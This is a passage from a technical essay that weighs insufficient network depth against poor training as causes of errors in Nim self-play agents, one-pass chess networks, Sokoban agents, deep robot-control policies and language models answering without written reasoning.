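| Wide | 8 | 1,024 | 258 | 8 |
| Padded with blank tokens | 8 | 512 | 1,032 | 8 |
| Deep | 32 | 512 | 258 | 32 |
| Looped four times | 8 | 512 | 258 in each loop | 32 |
| Writes down each room | 8 | About 840 | Up to 386 | Up to 1,032 |

If too few steps cause the errors, the wide and padded networks should start to fail at about the same k, the deep and looped networks should fail only at a larger k, and the network that writes down each room should succeed on all trails. If the wide network already fails on trails of two arrows, poor training is the likelier cause, because eight layers are ample for two lookups. One can check this by keeping the architecture and changing the training, for instance by adding labels for the rooms along the way, as Li and colleagues did with intermediate results in their synthetic tasks. If the retrained network succeeds, the original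 network had enough layers.

A network that answers its training examples correctly but fails on new tables may need more data, but having too few layers can cause the same failure. Liu and colleagues argue that a shallow network needs exponentially many weights to solve an inherently serial problem, and exponentially large data sets to train them.

### Nim as a control case

In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. When the heap sizes are written in binary, the player to move can win if any column contains an odd number of 1s. A winning move makes the number of 1s in every column even.

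| Heap size | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1, odd | 2, even | 2, even | 5, odd |

In this position, the winning move is to take the whole heap of nine, which makes the first and last columns even. Parity is in TC0, and a constant-depth circuit can try all moves in parallel, so both the best action and its value are in TC0.

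Self-play networks have great difficulty with Nim. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained AlphaZero-style agents on boards with five, six and seven heaps, which started with 1, 3, 5 counters and so on. The agents learned by playing against themselves, using a network to guide their search.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Search simulations per move | How often the value network identified the winner |
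|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | About 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | Over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | About 50%, no better than guessing |

With seven heaps, the policy network's preferred move was also hardly better than a random one.

Zhou and Riis's network could represent the solution, but training did not find it, so their attribution of the failure to a "representational bottleneck" is misleading. The network was an LSTM that read the board one symbol at a time, which gave it 55 sequential updates on the largest board. It had to remember only the size of the current heap, from 0 to 13, and whether each of four columns was odd or even, which makes 14 × 16 = 224 combinations. Zhou and Riis also grant that an LSTM can in theory compute parity.

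Two control experiments support this explanation. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the policy and value networks with lookup tables and kept the rest of the training on five heaps the same. The policy table became about twice as accurate as the policy network, and both tables reached about 80 per cent accuracy. Self-play therefore produced enough data for a learner that did not have to generalize. On seven heaps, which have 168 times as many positions, a lack of data may have added to the problem.

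The second control gave each player separate heaps. A player's best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, to avoid running out first, and the network learned this within ten training iterations. However, this change removes the need to compute parity and also the need to use heap sizes at all, so the network's success is weak evidence about why ordinary Nim is hard to learn.

Search did not always correct the network either. In one position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the policy assigned 97.4 per cent probability to taking eight counters from the largest heap, which loses. The only winning move is to take seven. By the published percentages, the search used only about nine simulations out of 4.2 million on that move, although the whole game has just 3,840 positions. Zhou and Riis found a similar failure in chess, where Leela missed a forced mate in five even after searching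 more than a million positions. They expect an ordinary alpha-beta search, which needs no policy network, to find such a mate almost at once. A lack of improvement from search therefore does not show that a problem is hard, because the network may have directed the search to the wrong moves.

Winning games can also hide errors. On a board with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one, the first player can win by removing the heap of two. That leaves an even number of single counters, and no later choice matters. An agent that has memorized this opening wins every game, but it may not know what to do if the heap of two remains alongside 57 single counters. It should then take one counter from the heap of two, because 57 is odd. Zhou and Riis call an agent that wins from the starting position a champion, and one that plays correctly in every position an expert. A champion does as well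 as an expert if only the reward from the starting position matters, so a test for expertise has to draw positions independently of the agent's own games.

### Chess with a single pass

Chess networks are trained for much longer and perform far better, so their remaining errors are more informative. Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers to predict the evaluations of Stockfish 16, a leading search-based chess engine. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in 10 million Lichess games, producing 15.3 billion evaluations. The largest network had 16 layers and 270 million parameters. To choose a move, it ran once for each legal move and picked the one with the highest predicted value.

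This player reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against bots there and 2299 in the engine tournament. Its teacher rated 2711 in the same tournament. The gap of 412 points has several causes, and some of them have nothing to do with depth:

- The network did not receive the earlier positions, so it could not see a draw by repetition coming.
- The training labels gave every forced mate a winning chance of 100 per cent. The network therefore had no reason to prefer a mate in three to a mate in five, and it sometimes wandered about in won positions.
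- It made occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more severely than people do.

Ruoss and colleagues worked around the second problem by using Stockfish to choose among the top five moves when all of them scored above 99 per cent. The ratings may therefore partly reflect search.

In the same experiments, networks of 7 million parameters or more began to overfit when trained on only 10,000 games. With 100,000 games the overfitting stopped, and accuracy kept rising as the data grew. Depth had a less regular effect. At the same parameter count, a two-layer network solved 54.7 per cent of the puzzles, but a four-layer network solved only 40.5 per cent. The extra layers can hardly explain this drop, so differences in width or training quality must have affected the results.

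By 2026, the strongest one-pass player had overtaken this network without using more layers. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a Leela network with 15 layers and 191 million parameters. The network treats each square as a token and adjusts its attention to the geometry of the position. It was trained on data from games that an earlier Leela network had played with search.

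| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, one pass | 2374 ± 37 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Chessformer, one pass for each legal move | 2466 ± 36 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues, one pass for each legal move | 2299 ± 36 | 94.2% | 427 billion |

The one-pass Chessformer is 75 points stronger than the older network and uses about a fifty-sixth of the computation. In a separate comparison of small networks, Monroe and colleagues gained 83 points by replacing only a standard encoding of the squares' positions. A good part of the older network's shortfall therefore came from its design and training.

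These ratings depend on the pool of opponents. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for this reason, and notes that nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls. Master-level play on the ordinary board is also compatible with the worst-case theorems.

Search added 566 points to the older Leela network's rating in the tournament by Ruoss and colleagues, and raised its puzzle accuracy from 88.6 to 99.6 per cent. The value network alone, with only one move of lookahead, reached 95.9 per cent, so about two thirds of the improvement on puzzles required almost no extra sequential steps.

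### The positions that one pass gets wrong

If network depth is the limit, errors should be more common in positions where the right move depends on a long chain of replies. Miłosz and colleagues tested the 15-layer network on forced mates, using 20,000 positions for each length up to four moves and 4,465 positions for mates in five. On each turn, the network ran a new forward pass and had to find a move that kept the forced mate.

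A longer mate therefore gives the network more chances to fail. To correct for this, the last column below shows each success rate divided by the rate for mates one move shorter. This rough calculation, which is not in the paper, estimates how often the network finds the first move. It assumes that the position after a correct first move is about as hard as the shorter puzzles.

| Forced mate in | Whole mate found | Estimated accuracy on the first move |
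|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

About two fifths of the decline from mate in one to mate in five disappears. The rest is consistent with a limit on depth but does not establish one, because longer mates may also be rarer in the training games and involve less obvious moves.

Retraining shows that the network could do better with the same layers. Miłosz and colleagues trained it through self-play without search for 2,000 steps, rewarding wins and draws and penalizing it for abandoning moves that the original network had rated highly. Accuracy rose from 77.2 to 81.4 per cent on mates in four and from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent on a set of 100,000 mixed puzzles, but playing strength hardly changed.

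In another experiment, the network was trained directly on the solutions to other puzzles. Its error rate on the same 100,000 puzzles fell from 6.15 to 3.20 per cent. Nearly half the errors disappeared without any additional layers, so insufficient depth cannot have made those errors unavoidable. But the retrained network became much worse at whole games. Its rating fell by 258 points, and it scored about 22 per cent against the original. It had improved on the kind of position in its new training data at the expense of others, so puzzle accuracy is a poor measure of how much reward a policy loses.

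The first kind of retraining mostly corrected errors where the original network had ranked the right move close to the top. That network had chosen a wrong move in 6,840 of 231,739 puzzle positions, and in 71 per cent of these it ranked the right move second. The retrained network corrected 29 per cent of the errors where the right move had ranked second, 11 per cent of those where it had ranked third, and none of the 186 where it had ranked sixth or lower.

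Those persistent errors may come from too few layers, but the experiment cannot show this. An agent that learns from its own games can only reinforce moves it tries, and it rarely tries moves it gives a very low probability. A better test would train networks of different depths on the correct moves for these positions and see which networks learned to solve new positions.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

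A network without search may still compute future moves within its layers. Miłosz and colleagues credit Jenner and others (2024) with evidence that a Leela network has learned to look ahead to future optimal moves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes the network as a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. Jenner and others had adapted it to read only the current board, which makes it easier to create a slightly altered position for activation patching. Activation patching copies internal vectors from one run of the network into another. If copying the vectors for a particular square changes the chosen move, the network was using the information in those vectors.

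Look-ahead of this kind shows that a network's layers can carry out part of the planning without a search program, so the network is not limited to judging positions by appearance. Because a network can examine several lines in parallel, the number of moves in a puzzle is only a loose guide to the number of layers needed to solve it.

A network can also find the right move and then not play it. Miłosz and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Sandmann and others of a smaller network related to their own. On puzzles with a single winning move, the intermediate layers often favoured that move, but the final layer replaced it with a safer one. When the researchers weakened the preference for safer moves inside the network, most of the suppressed winning moves returned. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines the network that Jenner and others studied and argues that learned preferences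 override its look-ahead.

These errors probably come from training, because the network had enough layers to find the move. One likely source is the training target, which was how often a search had visited each move. A search also visits moves that turn out not to be best. Miłosz and colleagues add that the training positions came from games played with search, and a network playing without search reaches different positions.

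### Extra thinking time in Sokoban

Experiments on Sokoban vary the number of computation steps without changing the network's weights. They use the DRC, a recurrent network that keeps a hidden state from one move to the next. Researchers can make the agent stand still for a few moves at the start of a puzzle, which gives it more sequential computation on the same board but no new information about the puzzle.

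*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that its agent's success rate rises by 4.7 per cent when the agent receives the first observation ten times. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) took an agent trained on easier levels and gave it between zero and five thinking steps on 1,000 medium and hard levels. That agent also solved more puzzles with thinking steps than without them.

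The gains are larger where we would expect them if depth were a limit. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) finds that thinking time helps more on levels with longer optimal solutions, and that it also helps on levels where the obvious way to place the first boxes is a mistake. On levels of the second kind, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without extra time, and six thinking steps prevented this. Early, irreversible choices like these can make the best action hard to compute.

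Measurements inside the network are consistent with this explanation. The same study trained probes to read the agent's intended moves from its hidden state and found that the plan became more accurate with each thinking step. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that many parts of the network directly represent a tendency to move in a given direction, either soon or later on. The agent often pauses of its own accord before acting, and its plan changes faster during these pauses.

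Of the game experiments described here, these give the best evidence that too few steps can reduce a trained agent's reward. The same weights do better with more thinking steps, which add no data, so poor training alone would not explain the improvement. But thinking steps add total computation as well as sequential computation, and separating the two would also require testing a wider network that does the same amount of computation in fewer steps. Better training might also teach the agent to make the same plan in fewer passes. The results therefore show that this agent had too few steps, but another network of the same depth might have enough.

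### Very deep networks for simulated robots

Wang, Bortkiewicz and their co-workers (2025) tested depth on a much larger scale in robot control. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, they used networks of up to 1,024 layers, while most work on reinforcement learning uses about two to five. Their agents controlled simulated bodies and arms and had to reach commanded goals. The agents began by exploring at random and had no demonstrations or rewards to learn from.

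Greater depth improved performance by a factor of between 2 and 50, depending on the task, and also changed the kind of behaviour the agents learned. The shallow networks may have had too few layers for the tasks, but two other differences could also explain the results. Adding layers adds parameters unless the layers are narrower, so a fair comparison has to include a shallow, wide network with as many parameters as the deep one. A deeper network may also explore better and so collect better data for its own training. Researchers could remove this second effect by training shallow and deep networks on the same recorded experience from the deepest agent.

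The tasks also have no known lower bound on depth. A robot policy runs a new forward pass at every time step, and the body's position reflects the result of all the policy's earlier actions. Three layers were enough to control simulated bodies in Feng and Zhong's experiments. A network may need hundreds of layers to learn a behaviour by exploration even if a much shallower network could carry it out.

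### Language models that answer directly

The simplest test for a language model is to compare its direct answers with those it gives after written reasoning. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that written reasoning helps most on tasks with several dependent steps, such as manipulating symbols or combining logical statements. On questions that mainly test knowledge or common sense, it often makes almost no difference, and on some tasks it lowers accuracy.

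A limit on serial computation would produce this pattern, because looking up a fact takes few steps while a logical derivation may take many. But the models have also learned from many worked solutions, and writing out the steps lets them follow a familiar procedure. *Opening the Black Box* adds that small changes to a prompt's wording can strongly affect the answers. The difference between direct answers and those with written steps therefore combines the effects of depth and training.

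A useful control is to give the model meaningless filler tokens in place of written reasoning. If filler helps as much as reasoning, the model lacked parallel computation rather than sequential steps. The filler that Li and colleagues discuss, a row of dots, did not help. This is consistent with a lack of sequential steps, but it could also mean that the model had never learned to use the dots.

Baert tests how long a chain of calculations GPT-6 Astra can complete without writing down intermediate steps, which comes closer to measuring serial computation. But if the prompt spells out every calculation, a longer chain also makes the prompt longer and less familiar. The room puzzle avoids this because only k, the number of arrows to follow, changes. A model that reliably followed 10 arrows but not 40 would have read the same amount of text both times, and it could then retry the longer trail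 while writing down each room.
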